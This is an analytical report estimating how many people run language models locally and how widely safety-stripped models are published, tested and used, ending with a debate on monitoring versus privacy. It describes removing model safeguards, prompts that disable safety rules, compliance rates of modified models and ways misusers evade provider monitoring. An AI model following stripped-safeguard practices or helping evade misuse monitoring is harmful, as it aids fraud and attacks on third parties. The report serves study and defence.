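The high result is a thousand times the low one, although none of the assumed values is absurd. Only the share of downloads made by people has much evidence behind it. The filtered data of Longpre and colleagues contain 2.2 billion downloads. That is about 5% of the hub's raw total, within the assumed range of 1% to 20%. But the filters also remove repeat downloads by people, and the data include downloads of image generators and search models.

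The geometric midpoint of the range is about 11 million machines, which is close to Ollama's 8.9 million monthly developers. The match is a coincidence, since the midpoint would have been 3.4 million if the low case had put the share made by people at 0.1%.

The estimate also depends on the period chosen. In February 2026, Qwen and the eight next-largest developers had 224.8 million downloads. Under the same assumptions, those downloads imply between 45,000 and 45 million machines. A single month leaves out people who still use a model they downloaded earlier, while a full year counts people again each time they switch to a newer model.

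The calculation omits some downloads, including most repackaged copies, all pulls from Ollama's catalogue, and downloads from other hubs, such as ModelScope in China.

Better research would reduce the uncertainty, but the range would remain wide even if each of the three assumed values were known to within a factor of two in either direction. If all three errors pushed the result in the same direction, it could still be eight times too high or too low, a 64-fold range. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be about 11-fold.

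### The multiplier method

Researchers who study hidden populations, such as people who use illegal drugs, often need only one unknown value. They take a count of the people who appear in some record and divide it by the share of the population that the record covers:

N = n ÷ p

For example, suppose a city's clinics treated 200 people for heroin addiction last year, and 10% of surveyed heroin users said those clinics had treated them that year. The city then has about 200 ÷ 0.10 = 2,000 heroin users.

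The method works if the count contains no duplicates, if the count and the share refer to the same place, period and kind of person, and if the people surveyed are typical of the hidden population. An error of a given size in the share changes the estimate most when the share is small. If the true share in the example were 5%, the city would have 4,000 heroin users.

Counts that could serve as n are easy to find for local models. Drupal, a program for building websites, has a module that connects a site to Ollama, and the *Ollama Provider project page* gives a usage figure of 361 for the week starting 14 June 2026. That figure would imply 361,000 Ollama installations if one in 1,000 served a Drupal site, and 36 million if one in 100,000 did. A share of one in about 24,700 would reproduce Ollama's 8.9 million, but there is no other reason to choose that share.

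The module's count also grew by 62% from late February to mid-June. Drupal users may have been discovering a fairly new module, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that Ollama use grew.

Estimating the number of Ollama machines from exposed servers is also circular if the exposure rate comes from the developer count. Dividing the 10,600 servers that Censys found in September 2025 by Ollama's 8.9 million developers gives a rate of about 0.12%, and dividing the servers by that rate just returns 8.9 million. The rate has to be measured independently, for example by testing the machines of a random sample of Ollama users who agree to it.

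That sample would have to be very large. Suppose researchers tested 5,000 machines and found five exposed, a rate of 0.1%. The estimate would be 10.6 million machines, but with only five cases, sampling error alone would give a 95% range of about 4.5 million to 33 million. The people who agreed to the test might also be more careful about security than most.

### Developer surveys

For developers, the missing share comes from a survey. The calculation runs in the other direction, because the size of the whole population is known, at least roughly:

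Ollama users = number of developers × share who use Ollama

The shares come from Stack Overflow (2025). At least 3.9% of its respondents had used Ollama in the past year, and at most 25.7% of those who answered a question about newer technologies had used it regularly.

The number of developers is uncertain. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) puts it at 48.4 million, including amateurs. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* breaks down an earlier SlashData estimate, which included 36.5 million professionals. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* gives about 19.6 million professionals for 2024. *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption*, from the research firm Evans Data, gives 27 million developers in all.

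| Population | Developers | Ollama users at 3.9% | Ollama users at 25.7% | 8.9 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, professionals | 19.6 million | 0.8 million | 5.0 million | 45% |
| Evans Data, all | 27 million | 1.1 million | 6.9 million | 33% |
| SlashData, professionals | 36.5 million | 1.4 million | 9.4 million | 24% |
| SlashData, all | 48.4 million | 1.9 million | 12.4 million | 18% |

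The survey calculation gives between 0.8 million and 12.4 million users, a 16-fold range. The range from downloads is much wider and contains all of the survey range, so the download calculation does not narrow the survey estimate.

SlashData's total for all developers is probably the best match for the survey. Professionals make up about 78% of both Stack Overflow's respondents and SlashData's 47 million developers. SlashData says it starts from GitHub accounts, Stack Overflow accounts and employment statistics for the US and the EU, then calibrates them with its own survey of more than 10,000 developers. It leaves out downloads and IP addresses because one developer can generate many of each, which is the main weakness of download counts.

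Still, SlashData counts nearly twice as many professional developers as JetBrains does, for dates about a year apart. Either the two companies define a professional developer differently, or one of them is badly wrong. Stack Overflow's newer survey is harder to match to these counts. According to Our World in Data, the survey stopped asking people in 2026 whether they were developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead used those who create code as a primary part of their job. Nobody has published a world total for that group.

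The 3.9% is also uncertain because developers chose whether to take the survey. If Ollama users were twice as likely as other developers to respond, the minimum for all developers would be about 2%, and every figure in the third column would halve.

### The gap between the surveys and Ollama's count

Ollama's 8.9 million monthly developers are above the maximum for the two smaller populations and below it for the two larger ones. Timing explains some of the gap. The survey dates from 2025, and Ollama had only about 4.5 million monthly developers in January 2026, which is within the range for all four populations. But the survey asked about the past year, while Ollama reports a monthly figure. This makes the gap harder to explain, because a yearly figure should be higher.

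A comparison with Claude Code suggests that growth is not the whole explanation. JetBrains found that 39% of professional developers used Claude Code at work in mid-2026, and calls it by far the most widely adopted AI coding tool. By JetBrains' count of professional developers, that is about 7.6 million people. If Ollama's 8.9 million users were all professional developers, it would have more users in that group than Claude Code. This is hard to believe, even given that the two programs do different jobs and many people could use both.

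Evans Data reports that over 17 million developers use AI in software development, so Ollama's total would be about half of them.

The most likely explanation is that many of the 8.9 million are not developers as JetBrains or Evans Data defines them. They may be students, hobbyists, researchers, or people who just want a private chatbot, like the translator in the earlier example. Some of the 8.9 million may also be second computers or temporary machines. The surveys can't show how much each of these contributes. They also do little to confirm Ollama's number, because a range from 0.8 million to 12.4 million would have fitted almost any figure Ollama was likely to announce.

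### Capture-recapture

Ecologists have a way to estimate a total without knowing what share of it any record covers. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many have marks. The same calculation works with two lists of people or machines:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of entries that appear on both.

Suppose a university wants to know how many of its computers run local models. Its network logs show that 100 computers downloaded a language model this term. Technicians then inspect a random selection of computers and find a model on 80, of which 20 are also in the logs. The logs therefore include a quarter of the computers the technicians found. If they also include a quarter of all the university's computers that have a model, the total is 100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400.

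With so few matches, chance can change the estimate a lot. A standard correction for small samples gives 389 computers, with a 95% range from about 260 to 510.

The formula is also reliable only if the population stays the same while the researchers make both lists, and if they recognise every computer that appears on both. Appearing on one list must not make a computer more or less likely to appear on the other. The table shows how the estimate changes when one of these conditions fails and the true total is 400.

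| Problem | Matches found | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 400 |
| The university fails to recognise half the matches | 10 | 800 |
| Computers on one list are twice as likely to be on the other | 40 | 200 |

Finally, every computer must have some chance of appearing on each list. If professors keep some laptops offline and technicians never inspect them, the university's estimate will be the same whether there are 500 of these laptops or none. Adding more lists doesn't help if the laptops are missing from those too.

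The model hub Hugging Face has the accounts and IP addresses behind its downloads, the runtime maker Ollama has the IP addresses that check for updates, and the scanning company Censys has the IP addresses of exposed servers. The IP address is the only detail all three have in common, and it identifies machines poorly because addresses change and people share them. The companies also don't publish these records, and matching them would require pooling data that could identify their users.

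Even perfect matching would not make the lists independent. Ollama's update checks come from Macs and Windows machines, most of them behind routers that block scans, while exposed servers often run Linux. The lists therefore overlap less than independent lists would, which inflates the estimate. If Ollama had five million addresses, a scan had 10,600, and 100 appeared on both, the formula would give 530 million machines.

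Capture-recapture could work for narrower questions. If two companies scanned the internet on the same day with different methods, they could match addresses before many had changed and estimate how many exposed servers both had missed. They would first need to remove the decoys, and some servers would still block both scanners. A large employer could match computers by serial number, as the university did. Results from several employers would give at least some idea of how many machines a download serves, which is one of the guesses in the download calculation.

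### Published totals

Most of the totals for local use that journalists and bloggers publish come from software companies' own figures. Noqta's *Ollama Raises $65M Series B as Local AI Reaches Nearly 9 Million* (2026) reports 8.9 million monthly active developers "running large language models locally". The number comes from Ollama's press release, and the article wrongly counts people who use only Ollama's cloud as local users.

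The title of the investor's announcement, *8.9 Million AI Users* (Tunguz, 2026), makes a different change, describing Ollama's developers as "AI users." A reader who finds the same number in three places may think that three sources agree, but all three depend on a single count that Ollama has not explained.

The website Vucense reports a much larger figure of 52 million monthly Ollama downloads in the first quarter of 2026, up from 100,000 in the first quarter of 2023. The 2023 figure can't be right, because Ollama's first public release came in the middle of that year. The 52 million is also about 12 times the rate of new installs that Ollama announced in July, and that rate would have been lower earlier in the year if Ollama was growing as fast as it said. If the 52 million were people, they would outnumber SlashData's estimate of all the developers in the world. The figure could be a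 count of model pulls, or of automated downloads of Ollama itself.

Ollama also states that 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use its software. This does not establish heavy use, because the claim would be true if just one employee at each of those 425 companies used the software.

No published estimate of the total number of local users seems to include its own derivation with a stated population, period and method. Anyone who needs a total has to calculate it from the figures above.

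### A range for Ollama

Ollama is the best starting point because it is the only major runtime with a published monthly count. Estimating how many people used it to run a model on hardware they control, in a month around July 2026, requires three adjustments to that count of 8.9 million. The sizes of these adjustments are again assumptions.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama's monthly active developers | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |
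| Share that ran a model locally that month (assumed) | 40% | 90% |
| People per counted developer (assumed) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Allowance for people the count misses (assumed) | None | 30% |
| People using Ollama locally | 1.8 million | 10.4 million |

The 40% in the low case allows for people who use only the cloud and for laptops where Ollama starts at boot but nobody uses it. The 0.5 would be right if Ollama counted the average person twice, for example because of a second computer or a changing address. In the high case, the 30% represents offline machines, blocked connections and offices that share one installation.

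A defensible range is therefore about 2 million to 10 million people. The developer surveys, combined with SlashData's total for all developers, give a compatible range of 1.9 million to 12.4 million, although they cover an earlier year and leave out people who don't program. A reader who rejects Ollama's count entirely would have to use the full survey range, which starts at 0.8 million.

The upper end is easier to defend than the lower one. The true figure could be well above 10 million only if Ollama had missed a large share of its users, and a company raising money has a strong incentive to count them. The figure could be below 2 million if Ollama had simply overcounted, for example by treating every address that checks for updates as a developer.

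### A range for all local use

Many people run models without Ollama. SiliconANGLE lists alternatives such as LM Studio, llama.cpp, vLLM, the desktop app Jan, and MLX, which runs models on Apple's chips. None of them has a comparable public count. llama.cpp's developers promise "no telemetry" on its official site, so they may have no count to publish.

Even if separate counts existed for each program, adding them up would count some people more than once, because people often use more than one program and some apps, such as AnythingLLM, can run on top of Ollama.

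The multiplier method offers a way around this. If s is the share of all local users who use Ollama, then:

all local users = Ollama's local users ÷ s

Nobody has measured s. It can't exceed 100%, so the total is at least as high as Ollama's own, or about 2 million. If only a quarter of local users use Ollama, its upper figure of 10 million implies a total of 40 million. The quarter is a guess, but it is close to Ollama's share in the tally of posts on r/LocalLLaMA, where it had 18 of the 82 mentions of the four main runtimes, or 22%. Enthusiasts on that forum probably favour other programs more than ordinary users do.

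The range for all local use is therefore about 2 million to 40 million people a month, compared with 2 million to 10 million for Ollama. It covers only people who choose to run a language model with a runtime. Including people whose browser or phone runs a small model without their noticing could make the total far higher. The range also can't show how many machines are offline, since a laptop can do the same local inference with or without a connection.

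The most useful single measurement would be a count of the Ollama installations that ran a model locally at least once in a month, with duplicates removed. Ollama could collect it without identifying anyone, using daily tallies like those OpenClaw designed. At best, the count would replace the first two assumptions in the Ollama table, which together account for a 4.5-fold uncertainty, and shrink the range for all local use from about 23-fold (before rounding) to about fivefold. A reliable survey of which runtimes people use would help almost as much, because knowing s exactly would reduce the range to about sixfold.

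## How widely safety-stripped models are used

The share of local users who run safety-stripped models is unknown. The supply of these models is fairly easy to study because people publish them openly on Hugging Face. Their use is even harder to measure than that of ordinary local models because the usual proxies have extra flaws here.

### Three counts of the supply

The most recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It found 17,727 candidates with pages created between January 2024 and early March 2026. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and rejected 5,367 (30%) as false matches.

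Of the remaining 12,360 pages, 3,471 are original models, which their publishers modified themselves, and 8,164 are repackaged copies, or about 2.4 for every original. Another 547 are blends of several models, and 178 are datasets. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, while 61% of the accounts that publish originals have published only one.

10a Labs acknowledges that it used a single AI classifier and did not check the labels against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. At least one of its other figures looks wrong. It reports that safety-stripped models make up 6% of one repackager's output, but they were only 364 of the account's more than 26,000 models, or 1.4%. The search also covered only Hugging Face, so it missed ModelScope, private collections and files people pass to each other.

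*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts by searching names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored".

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a different method and identified 11,598 uncensored models. They collected 17,104 models and built a graph linking each one to the models and datasets it came from. They then trained a neural network on 2,436 models with known labels and used it to label the rest, based on each model's own description and those of its neighbours in the graph. The network could therefore label a model as probably uncensored if it came from an uncensored one, even when its own description was uninformative. On the models with known labels, the network was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search.

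| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Earliest models included | 2022 | No start date set | January 2024 |
| What counts | Any model without proper safeguards | Language models with a matching word | Models that GPT-5 judged deliberately modified |
| Total models | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,182 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,647 | 4,609 (pages with GGUF files) | 8,164 |

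The three studies counted different things, which is why their totals seem to show the supply falling by a quarter in the summer of 2025 and then growing by about 40%.

Lin and colleagues use the widest definition. Their list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral that never had safeguards to remove. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", so the 8,608 pages may include role-play models that still refuse some requests. 10a Labs tried to count only deliberate modifications, but its start date excludes everything from 2022 and 2023.

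The counts are closer without the repackaged copies, at 2,951 models for Lin and colleagues, 3,999 for Sokhansanj and 4,018 for 10a Labs, including its blends. Some of this agreement is luck, since the counts still cover different periods and use different definitions. But it suggests that there were a few thousand distinct models and that most of the others were repackaged copies.

The number of safety-stripped models has also grown quickly. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with one common label for them, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. 10a Labs reports that publishers released about 89 original stripped models a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase followed the release of a tool that automates the modification, so it mainly shows that these models had become easier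 to make. A hobbyist who publishes 70 models in a few weeks may have no more users than one who publishes a single popular model.

### How often the models comply

A label such as "uncensored" describes what the publisher intended. To see whether the modifications worked, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

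The exact figures are less certain than the direction. GPT-5 judged whether the models had complied, and on a sample of 300 answers its verdicts matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of cases. Verdicts from Meta's Llama 3.3 matched in only 68.3%, so a different judge could have produced a very different result. 10a Labs quotes an average of 74.1% for the modified models, citing the September 2025 preprint of the same study. The journal has since published Sokhansanj's correction of January 2026. Its library record does not list the changes, so anyone who needs the exact 80.0% figure would need to check it against the correction.

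Other tests also found a large gap. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models and found that uncensored models answered 69.3% without refusing, compared with 23.1% for censored ones. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests in a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each test defined harm differently. Sokhansanj's 50 requests, for example, include one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which is there because of Chinese regulations.

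Sokhansanj favoured the biggest model in each family, so the 20 models tested are also larger than most. The smallest had 14 billion parameters, while the most common size among the 8,608 pages was about 8 billion. The 80.0% figure may therefore not apply to the models that fit most easily on a laptop.

Even a perfect count of people with safety-stripped models would differ from the number who can get harmful answers from a model on their own machine. In these results, one unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the unsafe requests, while the modified models still refused a fifth of them on average.

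### Downloads and pulls

Published download totals range from 6.2 million to about 179 million. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the tool mentioned above, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026).

| Source | What the total covers | Total |
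|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Downloads of 7,771 models, to September 2025 | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues | Downloads of 11,598 models, to July 2025 | About 179 million |
| The Irish Times | Downloads of models made with Weidmann's tool, to May 2026 | 13 million |
| Ollama | Pulls of five Dolphin models, around late 2025 | 6.2 million |

The 179 million figure is the number of models multiplied by the average that Lin and colleagues report, 15,461 downloads per model. It is four times Sokhansanj's total, mostly because of the wider definition. Three Mistral models and four older models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families account for 73 million of the downloads. People download these general-purpose models for many reasons, so the total is a poor measure of demand for safety-stripped models.

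Sokhansanj's count of 43.1 million downloads is the better figure, though it omits 837 models for which Hugging Face showed no count. It is only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the time. It is 0.09% of Hugging Face's 45.4 billion raw downloads, but 2.1% of the 2.04 billion that Lambert and Brand counted for language models.

Weidmann's figures are harder to assess because he has not explained how he counted. Based on 10a Labs' monthly rates, his tool had produced roughly 800 original models by early March. His figure of 3,500 may include repackaged copies as well as models from March to May.

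Dolphin is a family of models that its maker advertises as leaving ethical rules to the user. Around late 2025, Ollama's catalogue showed about 3.5 million pulls for the newest version and 2.7 million for four older ones combined. The total of 6.2 million is more than the roughly 4.5 million monthly developers Ollama had in January 2026, so many of the pulls must be repeats, automated requests or downloads by people who had since stopped using Ollama.

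The count for one of the older versions, dolphin-mistral, then rose from 460,600 in that snapshot to 1.5 million on a later copy of Ollama's *dolphin-mistral* page. Such fast growth is surprising in 2026 for a model with 7 billion parameters that its maker last updated in March 2024. A finding by 10a Labs may explain it: 30% of the applications it found that work with uncensored models use one from the Dolphin family. If such an application pulls the model every time someone installs or tests it, the count can rise without anyone choosing the model.

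The method used earlier to convert downloads into machines gives a range too wide to be useful here. Under the same low and high assumptions, 43.1 million downloads correspond to between 8,600 and 8.6 million machines.

### Why downloads work worse here than for mainstream models

Download counts for safety-stripped models include automated traffic and repeat requests, but they also have problems specific to these models, some of which the usual ways of cleaning the data can make worse.

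Repackaging spreads the downloads of one model over many pages. Lin and colleagues classed about 75% of the models they studied as compressed copies, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one publisher's 192 originals. Longpre and colleagues drop every model with fewer than 200 downloads. If 900 people downloaded the same stripped model from six pages, 150 from each, this filter would exclude all of them. Adding the pages' downloads together avoids this but double-counts anyone who tries two copies. Mainstream models have many repackaged copies too, but the developer's own page usually gives researchers a large, stable count to start from.

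Copies in other catalogues split the count further. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. This suggests that Hugging Face's figures miss much of the supply that reaches these applications, though a mention doesn't prove that anyone followed the instructions. Ollama's own count is also split between copies. Its total for the official versions of one Dolphin model leaves out 171 pulls of an unofficial copy in the same catalogue.

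Model pages also disappear from Hugging Face. Triangle104, an account that had published 936 of the 8,164 repackaged copies in 10a Labs' data, is now gone, along with its models. The same search today would find at most 7,228 of those copies, although files already downloaded still work. One of the 20 models that Sokhansanj tested came from this account, so other researchers can no longer download it from the original page to repeat the test.

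The effect on download totals could be much larger if a more popular account disappeared. In Sokhansanj's data, one account received 21.5% of the downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. Without the largest account, the total would fall from 43.1 million to about 34 million. A researcher who compared the totals before and after might conclude that interest had dropped.

Model names are also an unreliable way to identify safety-stripped models. The word search that Lin and colleagues tested put about a quarter of the models in the wrong category, and 30% of 10a Labs' candidates were false matches. Name searches can also miss modified models. One of the models that complied most readily in Sokhansanj's test has a name that doesn't suggest it was modified, and a publisher who wants to avoid attention can choose a bland name.

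Finally, people can strip a model's safeguards at home. The Financial Times did this with Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times. Hugging Face would record at most an ordinary download of Llama 3.3, and perhaps no new download if the file was already on the disk. As the tools get easier to use, more people may make their own versions, and downloads of ready-made stripped models could then fall while use rises.

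Safety-stripped models also have little hosted traffic to compare with their downloads. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025 and found one uncensored model among 529. Lambert and Brand could compare the trend in mainstream model downloads with the trend in OpenRouter tokens, but that check is hardly possible for safety-stripped models.

### From 201 servers to 10,000 users

The scan of exposed Ollama servers seems to offer a way to estimate use without download counts. SentinelLABS found prompts that remove safety rules on at least 201 of 175,108 hosts, or 0.11%. The same share of Ollama's 8.9 million monthly developers would be about 10,000 people.

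The estimate fails because its starting figure, 201 hosts, is not a count of safety-stripped models. SentinelLABS examined system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Its count would include an ordinary Llama model instructed to ignore its safety rules, even if the model still refused requests. It would miss a stripped model without such an instruction, which is less necessary for a stripped model. In principle, none of the 201 hosts could have had a safety-stripped model while thousands of the others did.

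SentinelLABS also calls the 201 a lower bound, because it could see only the prompts that servers revealed on request. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) says prompts were visible for roughly a quarter of the models observed. It also says 7.5% of the visible prompts could enable harmful activity. That category is much broader than prompts that explicitly remove safety rules, so the estimate depends heavily on which figure is used.

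| Calculation | Share | Applied to 8.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| 201 of all hosts | 0.11% | 10,000 |
| 201 of a quarter of the hosts | 0.46% | 41,000 |
| 7.5% of a quarter of the models | 1.9% | 167,000 |
| 7.5% of all models, if hidden prompts resemble visible ones | 7.5% | 668,000 |

The last result is 65 times the first, though all four rows use the same scan. None of them is an estimate of how many people have safety-stripped models.

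The scan has other problems that better data on prompts would not fix. Removing decoys and servers counted more than once would raise the 0.11% figure if they rarely had such prompts and lower it if they often did. Some of the 201 owners may not have written the prompts, because visitors can change what an exposed server offers.

Safety-stripped models could be more or less common on private machines than on exposed ones. People who want to hide what they are doing would keep their servers off the internet, which would raise the rate on private machines. But anyone running an uncensored chatbot for other people needs a server those people can reach, so the rate could instead be higher on exposed machines. The 8.9 million also includes people who use only Ollama's cloud service, to whom the scan's rate does not apply.

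The pull counts suggest that the estimate of 10,000 is too low, but they don't provide a better one. If only 10,000 people used safety-stripped models through Ollama, the 1.5 million pulls of dolphin-mistral would average 150 per person. That would be strange if people made most of the pulls by hand, but it is possible if automated systems made most of them or if hundreds of thousands of people tried the model once and deleted it.

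A more useful scan would look for the stripped models themselves. Exposed Ollama servers reveal which models they hold, and each file has a digital fingerprint that stays the same when someone renames it. Researchers could collect the fingerprints of known stripped models from Hugging Face and Ollama and count the servers that have a match. This count would miss models that people had modified at home, and it would cover only exposed servers.

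### What people want these models for

The purposes of publishers and programmers are easier to study than those of users, because publishers describe their models and programmers describe their applications. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions and tags for words that indicated a function. A model can have more than one function.

| Stated function | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
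| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Lin and colleagues go too far in calling all ten of these functions malicious. Adult fiction is legal in many countries, although they also found role-play involving child abuse, which is a serious harm. A model for medical questions may exist because ordinary models refuse to discuss overdoses with a nurse. Offensive cybersecurity includes work that companies pay for to test their own defences. The table is better evidence that sex and fiction are common purposes than that crime is a common purpose.

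The two studies of GitHub applications found different shares to be malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues found 229, and two human reviewers judged 14 of them (6%) malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The reviewers found no open-source application dedicated to hacking or malicious code.

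Part of the gap must come from the studies' different search terms. Lin and colleagues searched for the names of models they had identified, while 10a Labs also searched for words that describe applications. 10a Labs' data contain 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so it clearly found tools that Lin and colleagues did not. GitHub may also have changed in the months between the studies.

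10a Labs also defines malicious applications broadly, including not only those designed for hacking, fraud or malware but any whose content "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". Even if every cybersecurity tool and malware generator were malicious, they would account for only 266 of the 411 applications classed as malicious. At least 145 must be something else, such as chatbots or adult role-play. The 25% should therefore not be read as the share of applications built for crime. It is an even poorer measure of users, because one application may have thousands and another none. The 1,643 applications had an average of about seven stars.

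10a Labs classed the remaining 75% as ambiguous and treated the choice of an uncensored model as deliberate. The choice may be deliberate, but the reasons for it can be mundane. About 16% of all the applications process documents, and the translator from the earlier example might switch to an uncensored model because an ordinary one refused to translate a witness statement about an assault.

Some people object to refusals on principle. Weidmann told NPR that a small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Dolphin's description reads "You decide the alignment" and compares users' responsibility for what they generate to that of someone who uses a knife or a car. NPR also cites experts who think these models have uses in cybersecurity research and in simulating terrorist attacks for the police. Nobody has measured how common these motives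 are.

The clearest evidence of criminal interest comes from underground forums. Lin and colleagues narrowed 16,106 listings from three forums to 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build local alternatives to paid criminal chatbots, so at least some people on these forums want to run the models themselves. The number of listings doesn't show how many succeeded, since one post can have thousands of readers and a person who follows the instructions has no reason to report back.

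General uncensored content is the most common function among the models Lin and colleagues studied, and general chatbots are the largest group of applications 10a Labs studied, at 37%. We can learn very little from these labels about how people use the software. A novelist and a fraudster could download the same chatbot, and only their prompts would distinguish their uses.

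## Whether misuse can be detected without usage records

An investigator who can't read the prompts on a fraudster's computer has to find the fraudster through other evidence, such as a victim's complaint or a seized laptop. Security researchers and defenders of private computing disagree about whether this evidence is good enough and whether anyone should try to collect more.

### The safety-gap argument

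SentinelLABS argues that open-weight models have created a "governance inversion", in which a few developers supply most of the models that people run on their own machines, but thousands of individual owners decide how to run them. Most rules for AI assume instead that a small number of companies operate the systems and answer for them. A cloud company can switch off a rented server if someone misuses it, but if the machine is in a house, a security team may see it sending spam and still have no contract or legal authority to intervene.

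SentinelLABS therefore wants monitoring after a model's release, procedures for disclosing flaws, and a way to coordinate the response to large-scale misuse. It does not treat open weights as inherently bad and accepts that the features that make them hard to govern also make them useful for research.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer who has released an open-weight model can't watch how people deploy it, spot patterns of abuse, or trace an incident to its source. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that has little reason to exaggerate the danger because it publishes open-weight models itself. The framework recommends more caution before release because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards.

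The argument gets stronger as the models improve. According to Lawfare, an independent evaluation found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with two leading hosted models released one to two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. 10a Labs found that the supply of stripped models is also large.

Much of the danger that SentinelLABS describes comes from exposed servers, which strangers can use to write phishing messages at the owner's expense. A password would prevent that without creating any record of what the owner does. The most capable models are too big for ordinary computers, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, which can afford the computing power and expertise. But a password wouldn't stop people from misusing a small model on their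 own laptop, and the hardware for that is cheap.

### The privacy argument

In November 2026, Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, made the opposite case in the Journal of Democracy article "Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom". His example is a dissident who needs help planning a protest overnight. A company that hosts the model she uses can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her laptop instead, the company has no requests to hand over.

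Gladstein points out that large AI companies comply with some government requests, as their transparency reports show. A promise not to look at prompts is therefore weaker protection than being unable to look. He adds that hosted services usually require a payment card from a trusted bank, which excludes many people living under authoritarian governments.

The strongest form of this argument also applies to well-intentioned monitoring. A system that could detect a terrorist's prompts on a private machine could also detect a dissident's, and the government in charge would choose which to look for. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, gives a related warning that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary users.

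However, Gladstein overstates how private local inference is. His dissident downloads an assistant and runs it "with no fear of any information being leaked". But the hub receives her IP address when she downloads the model, an assistant that searches the web sends requests to other companies, and police who take the laptop may find her saved conversations. Gladstein also concedes that local AI is at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal agents activists need. For now, some activists have to choose between a private model that is too weak and a capable one that somebody else can monitor.

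The more serious objection is that the same privacy protects someone planning an attack. Defenders of that privacy can answer that police have always had to investigate people whose notes and private conversations they could not read. Whether that answer is good enough depends partly on how much misuse investigators could detect only with provider logs.

### What a provider can do with its logs

Suppose a fraudster opens 20 accounts with a hosted provider and uses them to write scam messages. An automated classifier flags one account. An investigator at the provider reads the flagged requests, searches for other accounts that use the same wording or payment details, and finds the remaining 19. The provider bans all 20, adjusts its classifier, and publishes a description of the scam so that banks and other providers can watch for it.

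| Step | Hosted inference | Local inference |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a pattern | The provider compares requests from all its customers | No outsider receives the requests |
| Link accounts | Wording, payment details and addresses may match | There may be no accounts |
| Stop the user | The provider bans the accounts or limits their use | The downloaded file keeps working |
| Improve the safeguards | The provider updates the model for everyone | Users can keep the old version |
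| Warn others | The provider publishes a threat report | Someone else has to discover the case |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the same point about what developers lose, and adds that a host can discontinue a dangerous model. A developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Logs also let a provider study misuse across many cases. Anthropic analysed attackers who had used its models and found that the techniques they asked for distinguished the most dangerous ones, while their choice of a chat product or a programming interface made no difference. The company expects what a single request reveals about an attacker to matter less in future, because attackers increasingly build software around the model that carries out several steps by itself. Nobody could do a similar study of local users without access to their machines.

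Hosted monitoring can also miss misuse. A banned fraudster can open new accounts, and some attackers buy access from illegal resellers, so the account holder may not be the person using the model. Usage records also help only if the provider reviews them. The practical gap between hosted and local inference is therefore smaller than the table suggests when the provider neglects its records or the attacker takes steps to avoid detection.

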